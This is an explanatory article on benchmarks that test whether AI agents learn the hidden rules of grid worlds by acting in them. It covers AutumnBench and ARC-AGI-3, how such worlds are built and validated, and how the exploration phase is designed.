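# Testing Whether AI Agents Learn Hidden Rules by Acting in Grid Worlds

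## What interactive world-model tests measure and how they differ from question answering

Interactive world-model tests are benchmarks in which an AI agent, a program that acts step by step and sees the results, must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. Many use grid worlds, environments that appear as small two-dimensional arrays of coloured cells. The tests measure the agent's world model, its internal account of how the environment changes, which it can use to predict and plan. The two main examples are AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3. Researchers at the Basis Research Institute and several universities published AutumnBench, a set of 43 grid worlds, in October 2025. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game-like environments, in March 2026.

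One very small world of this kind is a black five-by-five grid. A blue bar fills part of the top row, one cell is grey, and one cell near the middle is gold. The agent can press any of four arrow keys, click any cell, or do nothing for a step. It gets no instructions. If it presses the down key, the grey cell moves down and the blue bar changes length. The bar also flickers when the agent does nothing. Most clicks have no effect, but clicking one particular black cell turns it gold.

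*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this world, a treasure hunt, to illustrate the programming language behind AutumnBench. The grey cell is a probe, and the bar gives a noisy reading of the probe's distance to the nearest treasure. Treasures the agent has not yet found look exactly like the background.

### The formal description

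Warrier and colleagues model such a world as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard formal description of an environment whose full state the agent cannot see. A POMDP without rewards has five parts, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T}, \Omega \rangle$. The table uses $\Delta$ for a probability distribution because the same action can have more than one outcome.

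| Part | In the treasure hunt |
|---|---|
| States $\mathcal{S}$ | Where the probe and the treasures are, which treasures the agent has found, how long the bar is |
| Actions $\mathcal{A}$ | Four arrow keys, a click on any of 25 cells, and the no-op, which lets one step pass |
| Observations $\mathcal{O}$ | The five-by-five array of colours, called a frame |
| Transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S})$ | Moves the probe, marks a clicked treasure as found, and resets the bar to the squared distance plus a random error of −1, 0 or 1 |
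| Observation function $\Omega: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$ | Turns the state into colours, and paints an unfound treasure black |

The transition function contains the dynamics, the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the action. The position of an unfound treasure is a latent variable because it affects the bar but isn't shown on the grid.

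With this notation, a world model can be defined exactly, at least for fully observable worlds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays below some bound $\epsilon$. That isn't enough in a world with latent variables, because an agent that knows the rules perfectly still has to keep track of where things it cannot see probably are. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of ARC-AGI-3, which it describes as a good test of finding hidden rules but only an indirect test of maintaining a representation of a changing world.

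### A static test for contrast

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) also uses coloured grids and unstated rules. The solver gets a few pairs of input and output grids, then must produce the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the input has green lines on a black grid, and in the output the black cells that the lines fully enclose have turned yellow. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but requires longer reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's official tests of both sets are question answering, because a model receives the task and returns an answer grid.

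The designer of the green-line puzzle chose example pairs from which the rule can be inferred, but in the treasure hunt the agent has to produce its own examples by acting. An agent that only presses arrow keys will never find out that clicks do anything, however well it reasons about what it has seen. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) makes the same distinction between older rule-learning tests, where the designer fixes the evidence beforehand, and tests in which the agent designs its own experiments.

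Each action also changes what the agent can see next. When the agent moves the probe, it gets a reading from the new cell but no further readings from the old one. A solver can reread static examples in any order, whereas an agent that has pushed an object into a corner may no longer be able to see how the object behaves elsewhere. This is why AutumnBench includes a reset action during exploration and some ARC-AGI-3 environments include an undo action.

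ARC-AGI-3 also counts every action against the agent, including those it takes only to find out how things work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) separates exploration actions, which probe the rules, from execution actions, which carry out a plan. In one game, the winning agent in the preview competition, StochasticGoose, used nearly 350 moves on clicks that did nothing before it learned which cells respond. AutumnBench sets no limit on exploration, so exploring more takes only time and computing.

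An agent can also give its answer by acting. For example, a tester can check whether an agent knows how the probe moves by giving it a target arrangement of cells to produce. Warrier and colleagues prefer this to answers in prose, which are hard to grade automatically, and to answers as programs or causal graphs, which exclude agents, including people, that do not store their knowledge in that form.

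Recent scores suggest that these differences matter in practice. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, all dated 5 November 2026. These scores measure the gap only roughly. The ARC-AGI-3 score falls steeply with wasted actions, so 2.55% is not the share of puzzles solved, and training data resembling the static tasks may have raised the other two scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has no such gap, with scores of 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% dated twelve days later. Still, a model can evidently be very good at inferring rules from prepared grids and poor at the interactive version.

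### Questions about the whole environment

A test needs questions that an agent can answer only if it has understood the world. Warrier and colleagues call these environment-level queries. The answers to these queries depend on the whole environment's rules and not only on the sequences the agent has observed. Examples are "Can the probe ever get from here to there?", "What is happening behind that wall?" and "Have the rules changed since yesterday?". "What colour was the third cell at step 12?" does not qualify, because an agent could answer it from a recording. Formally, a query is a computable function $q$ that takes an entire environment and returns an answer. AutumnBench turns such queries into scored tasks in altered copies of the worlds the agent has explored.

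A small constructed example shows why interactive tests are needed. An eight-by-eight grid contains a grey player and, in one corner, a gold cell inside a room with solid walls. In world A, clicking one particular floor cell, which looks like all the others, opens a gap in the wall. In world B, that click does nothing, but everything else is the same. An agent spends 500 steps walking every corridor and bumping into every wall, but never clicks that cell.

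For every sequence of actions $a_{1:t}$ that the agent has tried, the two worlds give the frames $o_{0:t}$ the same probability:

$$P_A(o_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = P_B(o_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

A next-frame predictor scored on these paths can therefore get every cell of every frame right in both worlds. But the player can reach the gold cell in A and not in B. The agent's record is identical in both, so any fixed method of using it to answer "can the player reach the gold cell?" gives the same answer for both worlds and is wrong for one. A single click would have shown which world the agent was in. Without it, no method beats 50% if the tester picks the world by tossing a coin.

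Even on fresh paths, an average score can hide a predictor's failure to learn the hidden rule. Suppose a new path of a thousand steps in world A contains the crucial click once, and the predictor receives the true previous frame each time. A predictor that treats the cell as ordinary floor gets the only step that tests the rule wrong, but still scores 99.9%.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in trained sequence models. Its simplest illustration is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

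Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 99% of its complete routes were valid. They checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, as a real map would. It scored 0.10 on a scale where the true map scores 1. They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The share of valid routes fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

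A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours better than one trained on shortest routes, which fits the idea that varied evidence makes for a better map. But the random-walk model was also much larger and was trained on about forty times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied routes.

Prediction can still be a valid test in principle. Vafa and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with finitely many states, a model has recovered the rules if it predicts exactly which next steps are legal after every possible sequence. In practice, no test set contains every possible sequence, and a model with an average accuracy of 99% still makes some errors.

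### Reward in a familiar game

A high game score, the standard evidence in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), does not show that an agent understands why its actions work. The agent may have only memorised a policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme case, a program released by the ARC Prize Foundation that has no world model. It scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 environments by replaying human games.

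Trained agents can score well in a game by relying on shortcuts. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can watch the paddle instead of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on variations of Atari games that remove such cues or make the game easier, for instance by freezing the opponent while the ball approaches the agent, or by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. The paper compares agents and people on 15 games, with one variation each. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice and a scored round on the original games, people did better on 13 of the variations than on the originals. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. These losses show that an agent's score on the original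 game doesn't guarantee that it understands the game. They don't show what the agents had learned instead, and a network can also do worse simply because the pixels are unfamiliar.

Success at many different goals is another matter. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, in the sense that one can compute the transition probabilities from its choices alone. Their procedure offers the agent an either-or between two incompatible goals and notes which it pursues; the choice carries information about which is likelier to succeed. If $n$ is the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most

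$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. For an event with even odds and an agent that never does worse than the best possible, chains of 51 sub-goals pin the probability down to within 0.1, and chains of two only to within 0.71. From an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, one can recover nothing.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and that every state can be reached from every other. A room that stays closed forever breaks the second assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case above. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption and also covers agents that act partly at random, but the resulting estimate is less accurate.

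### The case for static tests

Static tests are far cheaper to run than interactive ones. By ARC Prize's figures, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 cost $2.20 a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for testing models through outside interfaces, so a full run would cost about $264. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of between $17,332 and $49,791 for one model's runs on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 environments in September 2026. The models differ, and an environment holds several levels, but these differences are too small to account for the gap.

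Warrier and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per AutumnBench problem because of the expense, so chance may explain some of the differences between models.

The more serious objection is that interactive tests are harder to control. Everyone who solves a static puzzle has the same evidence, so a wrong answer points to faulty inference. An agent that fails in a grid world may have explored badly, forgotten what it saw, or reasoned badly from good evidence. The software around the model also affects the score. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only its own notes and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning between steps.

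Static tests can also probe a model's understanding in depth. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that the green-line puzzle is an environment-level query about a static world. *CivWorldBench* (2026) goes further by giving models written histories of 475 simulated worlds, from which they must infer hidden state and predict the effects of an intervention. The correct answers come from the simulator's internal records and paired reruns. Because the histories are prepared in advance, they cannot test whether an agent would have gathered that evidence itself.

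Interactive tests can regain some control by comparing a model's scores with and without being told the rules. *Witness* (2026), a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules and a stated goal, includes this comparison. It reports that telling Opus-5 the true rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8, so most of what the model lacked was knowledge of the rules. A smaller model with 27 billion parameters gained 2.1 points from the same help, so it could not use the rules even when it had them.

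## Building grid worlds with hidden rules

A designer makes a hidden-rule world by writing a program that the agent can act on but cannot read. The program's variables make up the state of the POMDP, and its update rules are the transition function. To hide part of the state, the designer stores it in a variable but doesn't draw it on the grid.

### The treasure hunt as a program

Warrier and colleagues wrote the AutumnBench worlds in Autumn, a small programming language for cause and effect on two-dimensional grids. The treasure hunt takes about 25 lines. The program sets up the black five-by-five grid, then defines three types of object. A treasure is one cell with an internal field, `revealed`, which decides its colour:

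`(object Treasure (revealed) (Cell 0 0 (if revealed "gold" "black")))`

The probe is one cell and has no fields. The bar has a field, `dist`, and five cells numbered 0 to 4 from the left. Cell $i$ is blue if $i$ is at most `dist`, and black otherwise.

The program then creates the objects. One line per object gives both its initial state and its default update, which is what happens to it at each step unless an action triggers something else. The probe starts at the left end of the second row, and three treasures start at random cells below the top row. By default they all stay as they are. The bar's default update recalculates its field:

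$$\text{dist} = \min_{k} \lVert p - t_k \rVert^2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the position of the probe, $t_1$ to $t_3$ are the positions of the treasures, and $\varepsilon$ is the random error of −1, 0 or 1. The program draws a new error at every step, with equal odds for each value, which is why the bar flickers.

Seven event handlers complete the program. Each pairs a condition with a change to the state. Four of them move the probe when the player presses an arrow key, and three reveal a treasure when the player clicks on it, for example:

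`(on (clicked t3) (= t3 (updateObj t3 "revealed" true)))`

A click on an empty cell meets none of the conditions, so nothing happens. (Warrier and colleagues describe a game that starts with one visible treasure, but their printed program starts with two. The rules are the same either way.)

The player never sees the position of an unfound treasure, the value of `dist` or the random error. The bar is the only clue to where a treasure is, and the program shows how much it gives away:

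| Probe's position relative to the nearest treasure | Squared distance | Possible number of blue cells |
|---|---|---|
| On it | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Next to it | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Diagonally next to it | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Further away | 5 or more | 5 |

A reading of two blue cells fits three of these positions equally well, so one reading isn't enough. But the player can leave the probe where it is and wait. If the probe is on a treasure, the bar vanishes in a third of steps, which never happens anywhere else. The chance of not seeing it vanish in ten steps on a treasure is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%.

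The formula uses the nearest treasure whether or not the player has already found it. A short bar beside a gold cell therefore gives the player no new information, and the player has to look for a short bar with no gold cell nearby. The player can also skip this reasoning and click all the black cells below the bar. Only 20 cells can hold a treasure, so finding one doesn't show that the player has understood the bar.

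### The 43 AutumnBench worlds

The AutumnBench worlds range from 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and 16×16 is the most common size. None has more than five types of object. Several of the programs are fewer than ten lines long, and one of the longest is 71 lines.

In 17 of the worlds, the dynamics are partly random. An agent there cannot reject a rule after one unexpected result, and has to repeat an action to learn how often each result occurs. In the other 26, one counterexample is enough to reject a rule, provided that no hidden variable changed in the meantime.

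Warrier and colleagues give each world one or more of nine labels:

| Label | Worlds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visible autonomous dynamics | 25 | Things visibly change even if the agent does nothing |
| Physical analogue | 15 | The rules resemble a real process, such as buoyancy or plant growth |
| Board and puzzle games | 14 | The world mirrors a known game, such as Nim |
| Clickable cells | 11 | Fixed cells work as buttons |
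| Multi-step reasoning | 7 | The agent has to chain inferences or coordinate several units |
| Atari-style | 6 | The agent steers one character, as in an Atari game |
| Emergent dynamics | 4 | Simple local rules produce patterns across the grid |
| Boolean logic | 3 | A logical rule controls hidden properties of objects |
| Latent autonomous dynamics | 2 | Hidden state changes even if the agent does nothing |

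These are the paper's totals, but its list of individual worlds has one more board or puzzle game and one more world with visible autonomous dynamics.

Most of the programs have at least one hidden field, a variable that does not itself appear on the grid. But the number of hidden fields is a poor measure of how much an agent has to infer. In the treasure hunt, for example, the player can tell the value of the hidden field `revealed` for any treasure that has turned gold.

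The two worlds with latent autonomous dynamics are harder in this respect. One has a hidden timer, so the agent has to track something that changes out of sight. In the rest of AutumnBench's worlds, an agent can mostly track the hidden variables by remembering what it did and saw. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether agents can find hidden rules, and *AGI Maze*'s criticism of ARC-AGI-3 could apply to it too.

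### The ARC-AGI-3 format

All ARC-AGI-3 environments share one format. The agent sees a grid of up to 64×64 cells in 16 possible colours. After an action, it may receive several frames in a row that show an animation, such as an object sliding. Each environment accepts some of these actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell at coordinates the agent picks. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the agent is told which actions are available, but not which of the up to 4,096 cells respond to a click.

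Nothing changes between actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells its agents that the games are deterministic and that every attempt starts from exactly the same state. The replay program from the previous section relies on this, because a recording of the treasure hunt would be useless if the treasures started in different cells.

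Designers write the games in Python. According to ARC Prize's *Create ARC-AGI-3 Environment*, a game has much the same parts as an Autumn program. Sprites, which are small shapes made of pixels, correspond to object types. Each level lists the sprites it starts with, and a function called `step` computes the effect of each action. Unlike an Autumn world, the game also has a function that checks whether the player has won. The guide's example game scatters coloured blocks at random, and the player wins by clicking on them all to remove them. Its five levels grow from one block on an 8×8 grid to 64 blocks on a 64×64 grid.

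That example is fine for teaching the code, but it breaks the design rules in the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report. Each environment must have at least six levels. (The report's scoring section assumes five, and the public game vc33 has seven.) It must also combine several mechanics, and the designers reject games that only make one mechanic bigger or harder. Level 1 is an easy tutorial on how to interact with the game, and later levels build on what the player has learned.

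The games may use only basic ideas that the report calls Core Knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize publishes only four-character codes for the games, such as ls20, and keeps their informal names private because a name could reveal the goal.

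### Checking that games differ

The designers also want each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To compare two environments, they ask whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs put together. If it could, the environments are probably too similar. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the lengths of the separate programs and $L_{AB}$ for the shared one, the test flags a pair when

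$$L_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(L_A + L_B)$$

The reasoning is that if two games share a rule, a program that solves both needs to contain it only once. But the threshold is lenient. Suppose two games each take 200 lines to solve, and a program of 260 lines solves both. The two solutions have roughly 140 lines in common, or 70% of each, but the pair still passes because 260 is more than 200.

A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the test can flag a pair of games only when those programs have the same length and some program of that length solves both games. Real solution programs are longer than they need to be, so the test may flag somewhat more pairs in practice. It is still only a check for near-copies, so the designers have to judge subtler similarities themselves.

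### Ruling out luck

A level is a poor test if an agent can finish it by accident, so ARC Prize's validation software plays the environments at random. One run of up to 50,000 steps checks that random actions don't complete any level. A run of 1,000,000 steps repeats this check for every level except the tutorial. Another million-step run tests for crashes, invalid frames and inconsistent hidden state. The team set a minimum speed of 1,000 frames per second for its game engine, at which a million steps take about 17 minutes.

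The block-clicking example would fail these checks. Even if all 64 blocks on its last level are single cells, the average number of random clicks needed to remove them is only about

$$4096 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64}\right) \approx 19{,}400$$

Random runs give only rough estimates of how often rare events happen. If an attempt at a level lasts 100 actions, a million steps amount to 10,000 attempts. If all of them fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3 in 10,000, but that doesn't show that the level meets ARC Prize's stricter limit of 1 in 10,000.

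The software therefore also maps each level as a graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each valid action is an arrow to the state it leads to. From the start of the level, the software tries each action in each state and merges paths that arrive at the same state. It compares hidden state as well as the visible frame, because two identical frames can lead to different outcomes if, say, a hidden timer differs.

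With the full graph, the chance of winning by random play can be calculated exactly. Let $W(s)$ be the chance of winning from state $s$. It is 1 in a state where the level is complete and 0 in one where the game is over. Everywhere else it is the average over the available actions $A(s)$:

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|} \sum_{a \in A(s)} W\big(T(s,a)\big)$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Some graphs are too large to explore fully. In those cases, counting every unexplored state as a loss gives a lower bound on the chance of winning, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound.

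Random play wins level 1 of ls20 once in 355 attempts, a rate about 28 times the limit. The designers accept this because it is a tutorial level. But the report mentions no such exception to the 50,000-step check, and it is hard to see how ls20 passed that check unless attempts on the level are long.

The limit applies only to random play. StochasticGoose won the preview competition with a score of 12.58% by using trial and error that favoured actions it expected to change the frame. An agent that searches a little more cleverly may still solve a level that random play almost never solves, without working out the rules.

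### Hidden rules or hard pictures

A level can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to its rules. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) argue that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception. Their own benchmark has 70 handcrafted games with hidden rules and goals, including one where lilies grow only on the graves of roses. The player sees only a short string of text.

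To check that discovering the rules was the hard part, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a plain description of each game's rules and win condition, without strategy advice. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. This is the same kind of comparison as in *Witness*, and a designer can run it on any hidden-rule world.

Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people, though it had scored only 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 set in March 2026. This suggests the grid format was an obstacle, but the comparison is loose. The games were not the same, and translating a grid into a short string requires deciding which parts of the picture matter, which is part of the agent's task.

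ARC Prize takes the opposite view. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers added software designed for such games. The model could evidently get what it needed from the frames, so perception can't have been the only obstacle there. But we can't tell from one game how much perception matters in the others.

### Handcrafted and generated worlds

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out three criteria for games that test world-model learning. First, the games must have a new structure, with rules that the player has to discover and that may change from level to level. New levels of a familiar game or changes to its parameters do not count as new structure. Second, ordinary people must find the games intuitive and be able to learn them. Third, the set as a whole must be diverse, both in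 the kinds of world model it requires (of space, physics or other agents, for example) and in how players can learn, which may include instructions or demonstrations.

Ying's co-authors include François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, and Joshua Tenenbaum and Zenna Tavares, who worked on AutumnBench, so it would be surprising if ARC-AGI-3 or AutumnBench did badly by these criteria. Warrier and colleagues say that AutumnBench meets all three, but its novelty is questionable. Ying and colleagues advise against using classic Atari games, yet AutumnBench has six Atari-style worlds and 14 that mirror known board or puzzle games. A model that recognises Nim does not have to discover its rules. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter about novelty, but it offers no instructions or demonstrations, so it tests only one way of learning.

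Building strictly novel environments is expensive. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the environments as handcrafted by human game designers. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, said that it had to hire eleven game developers. They started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but it was too slow for such simple games, so they wrote their own. For each game, the team criticised a half-page description, then built a prototype and tested it with people who had never seen it. Outside testers tried 414 candidates, about three for every game in the final set of 135. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* web page in 2025, each donation above $5,000 would pay for one new game.

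Programs can produce worlds for far less. The simplest method is to vary the settings of a fixed design. The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) generates a new map from a random seed for each episode and includes tiles whose effects are hidden from the player. A memorised route won't help on a new map, but the kinds of tile stay the same.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) varies the rules that determine how a command such as "left" moves the agent on a 17×17 grid with obstacles. It trains models on single rules and tests them on pairs of rules that they have not seen combined. Ying and colleagues would call this variation within a familiar structure. But unlike handcrafted games, it lets the experimenter know exactly what is new in each test.

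Language models can also invent whole games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model write and code new games, but they gave the players the rules. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) has 118 games, written in a language made for describing and generating games, and it also explains the rules to the player.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates worlds in which the player has more to discover. The system turns a theme into a description and then into a formal specification, which coding agents use to write and debug a program. Eight of the finished worlds use deliberately misleading wording. For example, poison may restore health and water may reduce it, so an agent has to trust what it observes over what the words suggest. ARC-AGI-3 uses no words, which avoids this problem.

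Their system also checks each world in three stages. First, a simple agent plays it to expose crashes. Next, a level generator has to produce valid levels, for instance ones with goals the player can reach. Finally, two language models play it, and the system discards the world if the weaker model consistently does better, because the rewards are then probably close to random. Of 100 themes, 65 passed, and Zhang and colleagues kept 36 after removing those that were too easy or too hard. Each environment cost $4.12 on average, or about $11 per environment kept if the total for all 100 is divided among the 36. None of these checks involves a human player, so they cannot show that people find the worlds intuitive.

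Developers can also use cheaply generated environments to train models before a test. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,300 environments for a few cents each. They are business-like problems, such as managing stock without knowing the demand, rather than grid worlds. The system solves a mathematical model of each problem before it builds the environment, so the best possible score is known in advance. After a model trained on three families of problems, its average score across five families rose from 0.204 to 0.815, and it also improved on eight families it had not trained on.

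This helps with training but makes it harder to build a lasting test from a generator. ARC Prize believes something similar happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose public and private tasks were so alike that models could train on huge numbers of imitations. This is a strong reason to handcraft the private games and make them unlike the public ones.

Handcrafted games also become less useful as tests over time. Ying and colleagues point out that a game stops being novel once players have experience with its mechanics, and suggest that a benchmark should be a process that keeps producing new games. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI GameStore*. A language model wrote each game, automatic tests caught bugs, and a person played the result and asked for changes, 4.7 times on average. They made 100 games, each in about 30 minutes.

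AI GameStore's approach is a practical way to reduce the labour of building games, but it does not yet produce worlds with hidden rules. It adapts popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, and gives the models that play them a description of each game. ARC Prize's designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one, and AI GameStore avoids that difficulty by starting from existing games.

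## Designing the exploration phase

Once designers have built a world, they have to decide how an agent may explore it. AutumnBench follows a protocol called WorldTest, which Warrier and colleagues published with it. WorldTest splits each problem into an interaction phase, in which the agent explores without reward, and a scored test phase in an environment derived from the one it explored. ARC-AGI-3 has no such split, so the agent has to learn the rules while it tries to win. The benchmarks also differ on most of the smaller choices:

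| Choice | AutumnBench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal while exploring | None | To win, but the agent has to work out how |
| Price of an action | None | Every action counts against the score |
| Ways to go back | Reset | Reset, and undo in some games |
| Waiting | No-op | No such action |
| End of exploration | The agent decides | A win, or a limit on actions |
| Notice of the test | The type of task | Only the instruction to win |

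### What makes an action informative

Suppose two switches, A and B, control a light according to one of four equally likely rules. Depending on the rule, the light is on when both switches are on (A AND B), when at least one is on (A OR B), when exactly one is on (A XOR B), or when A is on, regardless of B (A alone). In each trial, the agent sets the switches and looks at the light.

| Switches turned on | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | A alone | Information gained |
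|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | off | off | 0 bits |
| Only A | off | on | on | on | 0.81 bits |
| Only B | off | on | on | off | 1 bit |
| Both | on | on | off | on | 0.81 bits |

At the start the agent lacks 2 bits of information, because it would have to halve the four possibilities twice to reach one. The information gain of a trial is the average number of bits by which it reduces this uncertainty. Turning on only B leaves two rules whatever the light does, so it gains exactly 1 bit. Turning on only A leaves one rule a quarter of the time and three rules otherwise. Three equally likely rules amount to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, so the gain is

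$$2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.585\right) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that starts with B always knows the rule after two trials. If the light comes on, it next turns on both switches, which separates OR from XOR. If the light stays off, it next turns on only A, which separates AND from A alone. An agent that starts with A needs one trial a quarter of the time, two trials another quarter and three trials the other half, or 2.25 on average. If the tester stops both agents after two trials, the one that started with B is always right and the one that started with A is right 75% of the time.

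In this world, the most informative trial is also the one whose result is hardest to predict. That doesn't hold when results are partly random. In general, the information that an action $a$ gives about the rules $R$ is

$$I(R; O \mid a) = H(O \mid a) - H(O \mid R, a)$$

where $O$ is the result and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The last term is the uncertainty that remains even for an agent that knows the rules. In the treasure hunt, an agent may have parked the probe beside the nearest treasure, which it has already found. It then sees one, two or three blue cells with equal odds. That is 1.58 bits of uncertainty at every step, but it is all noise, so an agent that understands the bar learns nothing by watching it.

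### Free or counted actions

AutumnBench doesn't reward agents for exploring with fewer actions, so its score can't distinguish well-chosen experiments from exhaustive ones. Both switch-testing agents would get full marks if they explored until they were sure, and so would an agent that tried every setting a thousand times.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues for counting actions because doing so penalises brute force, accounts for the data an agent needs and the hazards it runs into, and allows a direct comparison between people and machines. In the preview competition, an entry called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%. Another, Fluxonian, completed only five levels but took 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. ARC Prize awarded second place to Blind Squirrel despite its lower score.

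Counting actions can also change which experiment is best, because starting with the most informative trial doesn't always take the fewest actions. Suppose both switches start off and each press flips one of them. The agent that starts with B, the most informative trial, now needs 2.5 presses on average, because half the time it has to turn B off again before it can try A by itself. The agent that starts with A needs only 2.25, because each of its trials is one press away from the last.

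An action count also reflects luck. If one of 64 identical cells opens a door and nothing indicates which one, a sensible agent may need anywhere from 1 to 64 clicks. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar problem in at least one level, where an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing. ARC Prize responded by making its human baseline less sensitive to exceptional runs.

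ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only actions that affect the game. It excludes reasoning steps and tool calls, so an agent can compute for hours to save one key press. The benchmark therefore measures how little evidence from the game an agent needs, and leaves the amount of computation to be reported separately.

### Reset, undo and waiting

Now suppose that one of the two switches sticks once the agent has turned it on, and that the agent doesn't know which. It turns on B first, the light stays off, and B turns out to be the one that sticks. The remaining rules are AND and A alone, which differ only when A is on and B is off. The agent can no longer produce that setting, so it can't learn which rule is right without a reset, after which it would only need to press A once.

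Starting with A doesn't solve the problem. If A sticks and the light stays on when the agent turns on B, the remaining rules are OR and A alone. These differ only when B is on and A is off, a state the agent can no longer reach. If each switch is equally likely to be the sticky one, either order leaves the agent unable to distinguish between two rules in a quarter of cases.

Resets are useful even when every action can be undone. In a deterministic world, an agent can reset, repeat the same sequence with one action changed, and attribute any difference in the outcome to that action. In a world with randomness, it can repeat a sequence unchanged to see how much the outcome varies. A reset also restores hidden variables such as timers, which the agent can't deliberately restore itself because it can't see them.

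The drawback of free resets is that the agent doesn't have to be careful. AutumnBench makes up for this in its planning tasks, where the agent has to produce a target arrangement of cells and can no longer reset, so it must avoid irreversible mistakes.

According to ARC Prize's documentation, a reset in ARC-AGI-3 restarts the current level, and two in a row restart the whole game. ARC Prize's Competition mode allows only level resets and one run per environment. Otherwise an agent could use one run to learn a game and another to play it efficiently, and the score would no longer measure how well it plays on a first encounter.

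ARC Prize added the undo action after preview players asked for a way to step back. Undo would also free the stuck switch. Unlike a reset, undo keeps the rest of the agent's progress, so it suits experiments late in a level, when a reset would mean repeating many moves.

The no-op is a control. An agent that presses a key and sees an object move can't tell whether the key moved it unless it also checks what happens when it presses nothing. ARC Prize's *Actions* doesn't list a no-op for ARC-AGI-3. If an object there moves one cell every turn, the agent has to press a key to see it move, then separate the object's own movement from the key's effect.

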